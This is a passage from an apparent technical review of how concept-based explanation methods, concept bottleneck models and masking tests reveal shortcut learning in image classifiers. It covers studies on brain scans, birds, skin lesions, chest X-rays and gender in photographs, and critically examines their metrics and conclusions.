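Rane and colleagues then examined two networks whose basis for prediction was unknown, both trained on brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One predicted whether middle-aged and older people binge drink and was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, and drinking explained almost nothing more once sex was accounted for. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but gave weight to drinking, body mass index and past addiction as well.

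When the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Retraining produces a different network, but it is still reasonable to infer that the original relied on sex, because the new network's accuracy shows how little else in the scans helped predict binge drinking. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original data, about 0.23, also supports this inference. With both groups split roughly in half, someone guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original network.

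The other network predicted people's age, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its predictions to age and less than 1% to each other concept, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe ranked many other concepts highly, starting with employment status. Rane and colleagues checked the five highest-ranked concepts from each method (eight in all, since two were on both lists) in two ways.

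To check accuracy, they sampled two groups of people with the same ages: one in which the concept no longer correlated with age, and a control group in which it still did. If the network uses employment, for example, as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the group without the correlation. To check dependence, they tested whether the prediction still varied with the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. A P-value below 0.00625 counted as evidence that it did.

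| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | P-value for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 1 | – | not possible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
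| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | – | 1 | not possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant. The three concepts that passed the test of dependence were ICON's top three, and Rane and colleagues present this as support for even its smallest scores. That support is weaker than it looks, because blood pressure missed the threshold by only 0.00025 and the scores of the concepts ICON ranked second to fifth all round to 0.001.

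The accuracy check also left out the concept each method ranked highest, which were employment status and scan date. The researchers could not build a suitable group for employment status because none of the youngest people had retired, and scan date had a similar problem. The checks do support the broader conclusion that the network makes little use of the other concepts the probe scored highly, such as sex and income.

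ICON can miss a concept that a network encodes nonlinearly, and it can't identify one that the auditor left out. Both kinds of missed concept add to the unexplained share, so that share can't be used to tell them apart.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

In place of deletion tests, Kumar and Ahuja use a measure called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness) to grade methods that find their own concepts. For each class, the explanation supplies a few concepts, the strength of each concept in the picture, and an importance for each. To rebuild the network's output, SURF multiplies strength by importance and adds up:

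$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

Here $p_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the rebuilt logit. If stripes have strength 2 and importance 3, and grass has strength 1 and importance 0.5, the rebuilt logit for "zebra" is 6.5. If the network's own logit is 8, the error is 1.5. SURF averages this error over all classes. It also converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 to 1.

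Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF by making explanations worse on purpose. They started with a perfect explanation, the weights of the network's own last layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and after that its directions too. SURF's logit error rose from 0 to 2.70 and then to 3.17. Two older measures failed the test. The error on one stayed at zero when the importances were random, because its calculation doesn't include them. The other uses a small network trained to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and one version of it gave the perfect explanation a higher probability error (0.865) than the completely random one (0.125).

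They then applied SURF to seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Each method found five concepts per class, or an equivalent total. The last row is for the completely random explanation from the check, which used the same network.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites activations as a few active features | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
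| HU-MCD | As MCD, on automatically segmented regions | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Uses several directions for each concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | Splits activations into additive parts and sub-parts | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Looks for directions that preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) | Splits activations into additive parts | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
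| CDISCO | Uses the main directions of variation | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | – | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation. The sparse autoencoder did best here, but its probability error on another network, VGG11, was 0.567. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

### Whether rebuilding every output is a fair demand

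ICE's rebuilt logits have the same top class as the network's in 98.9% of pictures, yet their error is worse than random. Kumar and Ahuja explain that most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. SURF also applies the concepts for "zebra" to pictures of boats, where they may give almost any value. That failure hardly matters to someone who wants to know why the network classified a zebra correctly.

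Whether an explanation works across classes matters especially in a search for shortcuts, because shortcuts cause errors on pictures of other classes. If a skin classifier treats bandages as a sign of a benign lesion, it may label a malignant lesion with a bandage as benign. An explanation of "benign" that holds only for benign pictures could not predict that error. It is therefore reasonable for an audit to require explanations that work across classes.

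Requiring exact logits is harder to defend. If a method doubles all its importances, the ranking of the concepts stays the same but the rebuilt logits double. ICE takes its importances from TCAV scores, which are unrelated to the scale of the logits. Kumar and Ahuja report in their supplement that they set MCD's importances from the weights of the network's last layer, which are on the right scale. This difference in scale may explain some of the gap between MCD and ICE. A user who only wants to know which concepts matter most could reasonably object to penalizing a method for the scale of its importances.

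SURF and deletion tests can also rank methods differently. The paper that introduced HU-MCD found it more faithful than MCD in a deletion test. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found that HU-MCD had a smaller error than MCD with few concepts per class, but a larger error with more concepts.

SURF applies only to a network's last layer, where the logits are a weighted sum of the activations. Explanations of earlier layers would have to pass through nonlinear steps that a weighted sum can't reproduce, and Kumar and Ahuja leave these for future work. SURF also doesn't measure how much an explanation tells people. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check has one concept per class, so it explains "zebra" by a zebra direction and doesn't show whether the network used stripes or grass. They therefore recommend pairing SURF with a separate assessment of whether humans can understand the concepts.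 Nor does SURF check whether the concepts are named correctly, since a vector that follows pasture rebuilds the logits equally well whether its label is "pasture" or "horse".

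## Removal tests on concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models learn each named concept from labels and then predict the class from the concepts alone. This should make them less likely to rely on a pasture to identify a horse, but the labels usually record only that a bird has a white tail, not where the tail is. A model can therefore predict "white tail" accurately from anything else that white-tailed birds have in common. To test for this, researchers cover the tail and check whether the prediction for "white tail" changes.

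### Three measures of locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict it. A model respects locality if its prediction for a concept depends only on that region. They measure this in three ways:

- **Adversarial change.** They hold the concept's region fixed and search for the change to all the other pixels that moves the prediction most. They call the result "locality leakage", although it differs from what most of the literature calls leakage.
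- **Swapping.** They compare the picture with other real pictures that have the same label for the concept, and record the largest difference between the predictions.
- **Masking.** They black out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compare how far the prediction moves.

If $g_j(x)$ is the predicted value of concept $j$ for picture $x$, and $M_j(x)$ is the picture with that concept's region blacked out, the first half of the masking measure is

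$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|g_j(M_j(x)) - g_j(x)\right|$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts. The second half replaces $M_j$ with masks over regions that don't overlap concept $j$'s own. The first number should be large and the second small.

Masking is the closest of these to a removal test with a matched control. The swapping measure doesn't hold the concept's region fixed, so it is also affected by ordinary mistakes, which can occur when, for example, two birds both have white tails but one tail is in shadow.

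### Shapes that give no clue to one another

Raman and colleagues began with artificial pictures that had up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. They chose the shapes independently, so the shape in one position gave no information about the shapes in the others. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and all of them learned to identify every shape perfectly.

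Even so, adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Deeper networks were still easier to disturb when Raman and colleagues held constant either the number of parameters or the area of the picture that each unit could respond to. Among fully connected networks, however, deeper ones generally did better. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on adversarial examples brought the average change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

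These results show that other pixels can disturb a prediction, but an adversarial search may find patterns that no real picture contains. The same kind of network looks much better under masking. In a seven-layer model with an adversarial score of 1.000, covering a shape moved the prediction for that shape by 0.500, while covering another shape moved it by 0.052. If triangles and squares are equally common, we would expect a change of 0.5 from a perfect predictor that loses all information about the shape, whatever it then guesses. This network apparently read each shape from the right place. However, Raman and colleagues state in the caption to these figures that they left masking out for the shapes, so the result should be treated with some caution.

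### Covering parts of birds and objects in scenes

Raman and colleagues used the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak length. They masked the pixels within a set distance of a body part's marked centre, except those closer to another part. For everyday scenes, they used ten kinds of object from COCO, a large photograph collection, and masked the box around each object.

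The removal tests covered the original concept bottleneck design and three newer ones. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector as well as a score. Probabilistic bottlenecks also represent how uncertain each concept is. Label-free bottlenecks use a list of concepts from a language model and need no concept labels. The table shows the average change in a concept's prediction.

| Pictures | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
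|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Original bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Original bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the bird images, covering the relevant part had almost the same effect as covering an irrelevant one. On COCO, covering the relevant region had a larger effect, but about two-thirds of the original model's response also occurred when the mask covered something unrelated.

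The comparison between the columns matters more than the size of the numbers. Raman and colleagues describe the changes as a loss of at most 15% in accuracy, but the numbers measure how far the predicted value moves, and the largest change to expect here is small. The 112 bird attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colours. If a bird has about one attribute from each group, only a quarter of the attributes are present, so an accurate model that switched to "absent" for every masked concept would score only about 0.25. A change of 0.113 could have been a substantial response to losing the part if the unrelated masks had not produced nearly the same change.

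In one example, the model still predicts the same tail colour when a mask covers the tail. Raman and colleagues then varied the mask's radius from 1% to 30% of the picture's width and let it cover neighbouring parts. Even with large masks, confident predictions about the tail's colour and shape changed little. They suggest that the model infers these features from the chest or head, perhaps because some training photographs hide the tail, so the model can predict its label only from other parts of the picture. Filling the masks with the average colour instead of black gave similar results.

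The masking results don't support Raman and colleagues' view that concept embedding and probabilistic models are promising, which they base partly on adversarial changes affecting these models less. A good concept predictor should respond strongly when the evidence for a concept is removed, but these models barely respond to either mask. On COCO, the probabilistic model has a larger ratio between the columns than the original bottleneck, but a smaller difference (0.016 compared with 0.049).

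A later test found the same insensitivity using blurring instead of black masks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred the relevant part of each bird, and a concept embedding model's score fell by 0.034, compared with 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The species prediction also uses the concept vectors, so it can respond to evidence that the displayed scores don't reflect.

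Raman and colleagues also varied the share of concept combinations in the training data. More variety generally lowered the swapping measure, which fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the birds and COCO with half the combinations. They therefore recommend varied training data. However, they reduced variety by discarding pictures, so the less varied sets were also smaller. In the bird data, every picture of a species has the same concept labels, so discarding half the combinations means discarding about half the species.

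### Birds without bills

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph and ran it through concept predictors trained on the same dataset. The predictors still confidently predicted that the bill was black, shorter than the head and of an all-purpose shape. For two of these concepts, they remained confident when the whole head was also removed. These hand-edited pictures are an illustration and don't show how common the problem is, but Raman's averages suggest that it isn't rare.

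Heatmaps had already suggested that concept bottleneck models may not predict a concept from the part of the image it describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept predictions back to the pixels. Their map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and their maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They found this with three heatmap methods, whether the models learned the concepts and the species separately or together. They also warn that such methods may be ill-suited to bottleneck models. The removal results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a heatmap being right.

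### Predicting a concept from its companions

Raman and colleagues offer a theorem about how well one can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose a model already predicts several other concepts perfectly, and that $s$ of their values serve as clues to the missing concept. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of pictures, and when it occurs, it points to the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem states that some predictor can use these clues alone and achieve

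$$\text{error} \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

For example, suppose the missing concept is "white tail" and the four clues are a white breast, belly, throat and back. Each clue occurs in half the pictures, and 95% of the birds with any one of them have white tails. The predictor checks the clues in order and predicts "white tail" as soon as it finds one, or "no white tail" if it finds none. The first term of the bound, 0.05, allows for misleading clues. The second, $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, allows for birds with no clue. The total is 0.1125, so the predictor would be right at least 88.75% of the time without using the tail itself.

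However, the proof multiplies the probabilities as if the clues were independent, even though white breasts and white bellies tend to occur together. In the extreme case, all four clues occur in the same half of the pictures. If half of the birds in the other pictures also have white tails, the clues can't distinguish them from the rest, and even the best predictor has an error of $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.275$, more than twice the supposed bound. The bound needs the extra assumptions that the clues are independent and that each is equally reliable whether or not the others are present.

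The theorem implies that when concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can be accurate without using the concept's own appearance. It doesn't show that training will produce such a predictor, which is why Heidemann's experiments with controlled correlations are useful.

Heidemann and colleagues generated scenes containing two to four 3D shapes and controlled how often a torus (a ring) appeared with an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). They could remove an object cleanly by generating the scene without it. When the correlation between the two shapes reached about 0.9, networks became worse at recognising the icosphere in new scenes where the shapes appeared independently. With less training data, this happened at lower correlations. When the shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but 43.1% for the icosphere. The networks had learned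 to recognise the torus, which seems to be the easier shape, and used it to predict the icosphere.

This problem can go unnoticed on an ordinary test set. With a correlation of 0.89 and half the training data, the networks' accuracy looked normal on test scenes with the same correlation. But in the removal test, they often still predicted an icosphere after it was gone.

Learning one concept badly also lowered accuracy on others. When cubes and tori always appeared together, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and 77.2% for cylinders, although cylinders weren't correlated with either shape. Training a separate network for each concept raised cylinder accuracy by 21.1 percentage points but left cube accuracy almost unchanged. Heidemann and colleagues infer that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the joint network failed to learn once it could predict cubes from tori.

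### Is it wrong to guess a hidden part?

A birdwatcher who sees a gull with its tail hidden behind a rock can reasonably say that the tail is white, and it may be just as reasonable for a model to do so. Raman and colleagues object that such guesses blur the line between concepts and labels, and leave predictions vulnerable to changes elsewhere in the picture. But masking the tail creates a situation in which guessing from the rest of the bird is sensible, so a model that uses the tail when it is visible and relies on context when it isn't would do poorly in a masking test.

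A model can also score well on the usual bird labels by guessing from the species, because Koh and colleagues assigned them by species, not by picture. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels match the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. Those annotations contain mistakes too, but a model that reproduced them perfectly would score only about 82% on the usual test. A standard bottleneck model scores 94.8%, which it can reach only by predicting what is typical of the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also warns against judging these models only on data with species-level labels.

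Saralajew and colleagues also have evidence that models use context even when the relevant part is visible. They built a bottleneck in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which patch produced it. They tested it only on pictures in which the relevant part was visible. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

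This model used the head even when the rest of the bird was visible. Its design is unusual, so other bottlenecks may behave differently. But Heidemann and colleagues found a related problem in a standard concept predictor for birds, which was less accurate when a bird had only one of two strongly correlated attributes than when it had both or neither.

Guessing a concept from other features is therefore easier to defend for predictions than for explanations. If a model recognises a gull by its head, infers a white tail, and then gives the white tail as a reason for "gull", the explanation is circular. Correcting the concept may not help either. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the model's second stage has learned to treat the tail score as evidence of the species. A user who changes the score after inspecting the tail gives that stage a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and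 colleagues didn't test how much this harms corrections in practice.

### Leakage

A concept score can come from the right part of the picture and still contain information about the label beyond the concept itself, which the literature on bottlenecks calls leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), give the example of predicting whether a digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", when the data contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always absent, so they should be useless. But a network could give "is a 4" a score of 0.02 for odd digits and 0.06 for even ones. Both scores mean "no", but the second stage can use the difference between them to predict whether the digit is odd or even.

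Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage with the knee X-rays. They trained bottlenecks with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. For one concept, the true value predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.78. A bottleneck that learned the concept and the grade together had an error of 0.45, close to the 0.42 for joint training with all ten concepts. Its single score must have contained much more information about the grade than the concept did. When the network learned the concept first and the grade afterwards, the error was 0.75.

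Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model predicted labels accurately from concepts that were uninformative by design, and rounding the scores reduced its accuracy to about 0.5, the same as guessing. Rounding is less effective on the bird data. Saralajew and colleagues note that if a network recognises the species and outputs the standard list of attributes for that species, the rounded list still identifies it.

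A model can have either fault without the other. If it predicts "white tail" from the breast but outputs only yes or no, it fails the masking test but does not pass on the small differences that Mahinpei and colleagues describe. A model that uses only the tail but gives gulls 0.97 and terns 0.91 passes the masking test, even though its score leaks the species.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), as cited by Saralajew and colleagues, argues that an accurate model may need some leakage when its list of concepts is incomplete. The list for the bird pictures is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues could predict the species from each picture's concept annotations with only 37.5% accuracy, while common concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Part of the gap may come from legitimate visual detail that yes-or-no labels can't express. But a user who sees only the concept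 names can't tell how much a prediction depends on that detail.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Reasoning shortcuts occur when a model gets the labels right using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. They are mainly a danger when the concepts have few or no labels. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied a task in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits themselves. But the model can turn every even digit into 0 and every odd digit into 1, which doesn't change whether the sum is odd. It then predicts every label correctly without distinguishing a 3 from a 7.

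If the model also has to learn the rule that connects concepts to labels, many more wrong solutions fit the data. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when the model had to learn it.

They then trained models without concept labels and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. A bottleneck scored 0.90 on the labels but 0.09 on the concepts. A model that received the correct rule in advance scored 0.99 on the labels and 0.43 on the concepts. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which allows no such shortcut, the bottleneck scored 0.98 on the labels and 0.99 on the concepts.

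Concept labels help but may not be enough. In another experiment, the training data never paired an even first digit with an odd second one. A model trained without concept labels scored 0.01 on such pairs. With labels for every digit, it scored 0.40, because it could still learn a wrong rule for combining the digits. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the second stage on correct digits and their answers.

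A masking test could miss this fault. The model that turns digits into 0s and 1s reads each digit from the right place, so covering a digit would change the right concept score.

### Repairing the concept predictors

The most direct fix is to show the model where each concept is. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trains a bottleneck model with marked regions as well as concept labels. For regions smaller than 1% of the picture, the model located the right area 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other bottleneck models. Marking regions takes more work than labelling whole pictures, and is impossible for concepts with no clear location.

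Heidemann and colleagues instead gave more weight in training to pictures that contained only one of two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.88, accuracy for the icosphere rose from 93.4% to 97.0%. At 0.94, where fewer pictures contained only one of the shapes, it rose from 71.9% to 80.6%.

Other repairs start with a person deciding that the model shouldn't use certain concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents CBDebug, a method in which a user deletes concepts that seem irrelevant, such as "beach" for a bird classifier. CBDebug then uses the model's scores for the deleted concepts to estimate which training pictures contain them, and reweights the pictures so that these concepts no longer predict the class.

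CBDebug computes the weights by shuffling the class labels and training a second classifier to tell real pairs of concept scores and labels from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose half the pictures show waterbirds and half have water in the background, but only 5% show a waterbird on land. Shuffling would raise that combination to 25%, so $\eta$ is $0.25/(0.25+0.05)$, or 0.83, and the weight is 5. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the pictures and get a weight of about 0.56. It also mixes images of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight pictures, without changing their labels, and then retrains the model.

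Six people used the method on two kinds of model, a post-hoc bottleneck and PIP-Net, which compares parts of a picture with typical patches from the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and context, such as the background. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and MetaShift is another dataset with a known spurious correlation.

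| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Deletion and reweighting | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deleting concepts made the post-hoc models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models had few concepts and had relied on the background instead of the useful ones. After users deleted concepts such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining produced a model with high weights on "water" and "bamboo", which also describe the background. With CBDebug, the leading concepts were mostly bird parts.

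The gains vary widely. On the post-hoc Waterbirds models, CBDebug has a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, and reweighting alone did slightly better. When a language model chose the concepts to delete, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on celebrity faces from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Better accuracy on waterbirds away from water is good evidence that a model relies less on the background, but it doesn't show that the remaining concepts mean what their names suggest. In the post-hoc models, CBDebug retrains only the final layer and doesn't change the concept scores. If the score for "orange eyes" partly followed the background before retraining, it still does afterwards. Enouen and Galhotra didn't test for this by covering the eyes in the images.

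Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, address a fault in bottlenecks that compute both their concepts and their classes linearly. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for a picture, $W_c$ turns it into concept scores, and $W_f$ turns those into class scores, the whole calculation is

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

where $W$ is a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can match an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called, much as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with random concept vectors. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on a hundred classes of everyday photographs with concepts named after random strings of letters, and again with terms from Roman law.

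Tapli and colleagues instead compute the concept scores with a small nonlinear network, which stops the two steps from collapsing into one. They also train the final layer to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck, which raised accuracy with sensible concepts from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier it imitated. With random strings, the nonlinear model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than with sensible concepts, so the choice of concepts now mattered. Its accuracy was still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so scores named after random strings still carried a lot of information about the class. Tapli and colleagues do not establish how much their models depend on such leakage when the concepts are sensible.

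## Removal tests on image models trained on ordinary data

When nobody has planted a shortcut, researchers usually don't know which cue to remove. They can instead hide the thing the label refers to, such as the mole in a picture labelled "melanoma", and see whether a network still predicts the label. If it does, there are three possible explanations. The network might not use the mole at all. It may use the mole when it is visible and rely on another cue when it isn't. Or the mask itself may reveal the label, for instance because a large black patch shows the mole was large.

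Testing a network on masked pictures after training it on ordinary ones shows what the network uses. If the network is instead trained on masked pictures, the test shows what information the data contain, as with Hooker and colleagues' retraining.

Most of these studies report the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen picture with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1.

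### Skin photographs without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues used 2,594 magnified photographs of skin from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection. They removed information about the lesion in three steps. First they painted the lesion black, which left its silhouette. Then they covered it with a black box to hide the border. Finally they enlarged the boxes to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture, to hide the lesion's size. They trained separate networks for each version and tested them on pictures masked in the same way.

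In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) report the scores. As a control, they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training pictures, so that every picture had the same surroundings.

| What covers the lesion | AUC, real surroundings | AUC, averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black silhouette | 0.773 | 0.727 |
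| Black box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Large black box | 0.711 | 0.598 |

Networks trained and tested on completely black pictures scored 0.50, as expected.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila take the lower scores in the last column as a sign that networks depend heavily on the surroundings once the lesion is hidden. The same column also shows how much information the masks reveal. In its last three rows, the pictures contain only a black shape on a fixed background, so any score above 0.5 must come from the shape's outline, size or position. The silhouette alone gives 0.727, which is most of the way from 0.5 to 0.773. Even the large boxes reveal some information about the lesion, because each was centred on its lesion and any box that had to be bigger to cover the lesion was left bigger.

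The real surroundings still add information, since they raise the score for the large box from 0.598 to 0.711. To identify it, the researchers marked seven kinds of artefact by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. The researchers think the networks are more likely to be picking up subtle differences in equipment or procedure than combining several weak cues. They also accept that the skin around a lesion may contain legitimate evidence. The cues aren't limited to one collection, since networks trained on ISIC pictures with the large box scored 0.715 on similarly masked pictures from a teaching atlas.

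The 2019 paper stresses that networks given pictures with the lesion masked beat dermatologists, whose benchmark AUC is 0.67. This comparison is weak evidence of how much information the masked pictures contain, because the 157 dermatologists judged a different set of 100 pictures and the networks had trained on hundreds of pictures from the collection they were tested on.

Each of these networks was tested on the kind of picture it was trained on. The study shows that ISIC pictures contain information a network can use in place of the lesion, but not that a network trained on whole pictures would use it.

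### X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained and tested networks to detect five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Some networks trained on full images. Others trained on images with the lungs removed or with only the lungs kept, cut out either along the lungs' outline or as a rectangular box.

Networks did well with every mask when tested on the kind of picture they had trained on. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, their AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. For pneumonia, networks trained on pictures with the box around the lungs removed still scored 0.74. A simple model that received only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the pictures without lungs must contain useful information beyond these three facts.

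The networks trained on full pictures also performed well on pictures with the lungs removed. For every condition, they did better on these than on pictures showing only the lungs, cut out along their outline. On the lung-only pictures, their results were close to guessing or worse for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). But networks trained on lung-only pictures detected effusion well, so the lungs contain evidence of it.

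Sourget and colleagues conclude that the networks use shortcuts. The networks may also have scored poorly on the lungs alone because a pair of lungs on a black background looks unlike any picture they had trained on. The study's comparison of activations supports this explanation. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the activations for full pictures had a similarity of 0.90 with those for pictures without lungs, but only 0.76 with those for lungs alone. When the pictures kept everything in a box around the lungs, the similarity rose to 0.89 and the AUC also rose considerably. The box restores the heart and other tissue near the lungs, which the networks may use as evidence, but it also makes the picture look more normal.

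The mask might explain why the networks succeed without the lungs, although unfamiliarity can't. The black shape shows where the lungs end, and the heart stays in view, which is enough to recognise an enlarged heart. Some of the fluid in an effusion may also remain visible outside the mask. The boxes hide the outline and much of the heart, so the high scores of the networks trained on those pictures are better evidence that networks use other cues.

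Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to look for the conditions. He found two of the 35 cases in the pictures with the lungs masked, one of them an enlarged heart. This suggests that the networks rely on something a doctor wouldn't. But the resident also found the full pictures hard to interpret, partly because he didn't know the direction of the X-ray, so the test doesn't show that the masked pictures contain no medical evidence.

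When Sourget and colleagues tested the networks on full X-rays from another collection, those trained without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63. These networks may have learned cues specific to PadChest, but they had also never trained on X-rays with lungs, so the low scores could reflect either the new collection or the new type of image. Networks trained on full X-rays scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.72, but still well below their scores on PadChest.

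### A mask that gives away the diagnosis

The same study covers glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The results at first look as expected. Networks trained and tested on full images scored 0.68, compared with 0.78 for images showing only the disc and 0.58 for images without it. When a box hid the disc, the score was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

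The high score for the disc alone may be misleading, though. Doctors look at the proportions inside the disc, because its overall size doesn't indicate glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues enlarged the cut-out slightly in the pictures of eyes with glaucoma and left the healthy eyes unchanged. The AUC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0, because they had learned to treat a larger visible area as a sign of disease. A heatmap would highlight the disc whether a network was using the disc's size or the proportions inside it, so it wouldn't reveal which.

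This test used networks trained on cut-outs, where the disc's edge stands out sharply against the black background. A network trained on full pictures may rely less on the disc's size.

### Predicting gender without the person

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) masked people in photographs and trained networks to predict whether annotators had described those people as male or female. As in the skin study, they trained and tested a separate network on each kind of picture. One kind showed only the mask, as a white shape on black. The table gives the AUCs for the COCO photographs.

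| What the picture shows | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Background, with the person's shape painted over | 0.796 |
| Only the person's shape | 0.748 |
| Background, with a box over the person | 0.708 |
| Only the box | 0.580 |

The person's shape shows clothing, hair length and pose, so a network that receives only the shape predicts gender nearly as well as one that also receives the background. The box provides much less information, but it still helps because women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. On COCO, the background adds a good deal of information beyond the box.

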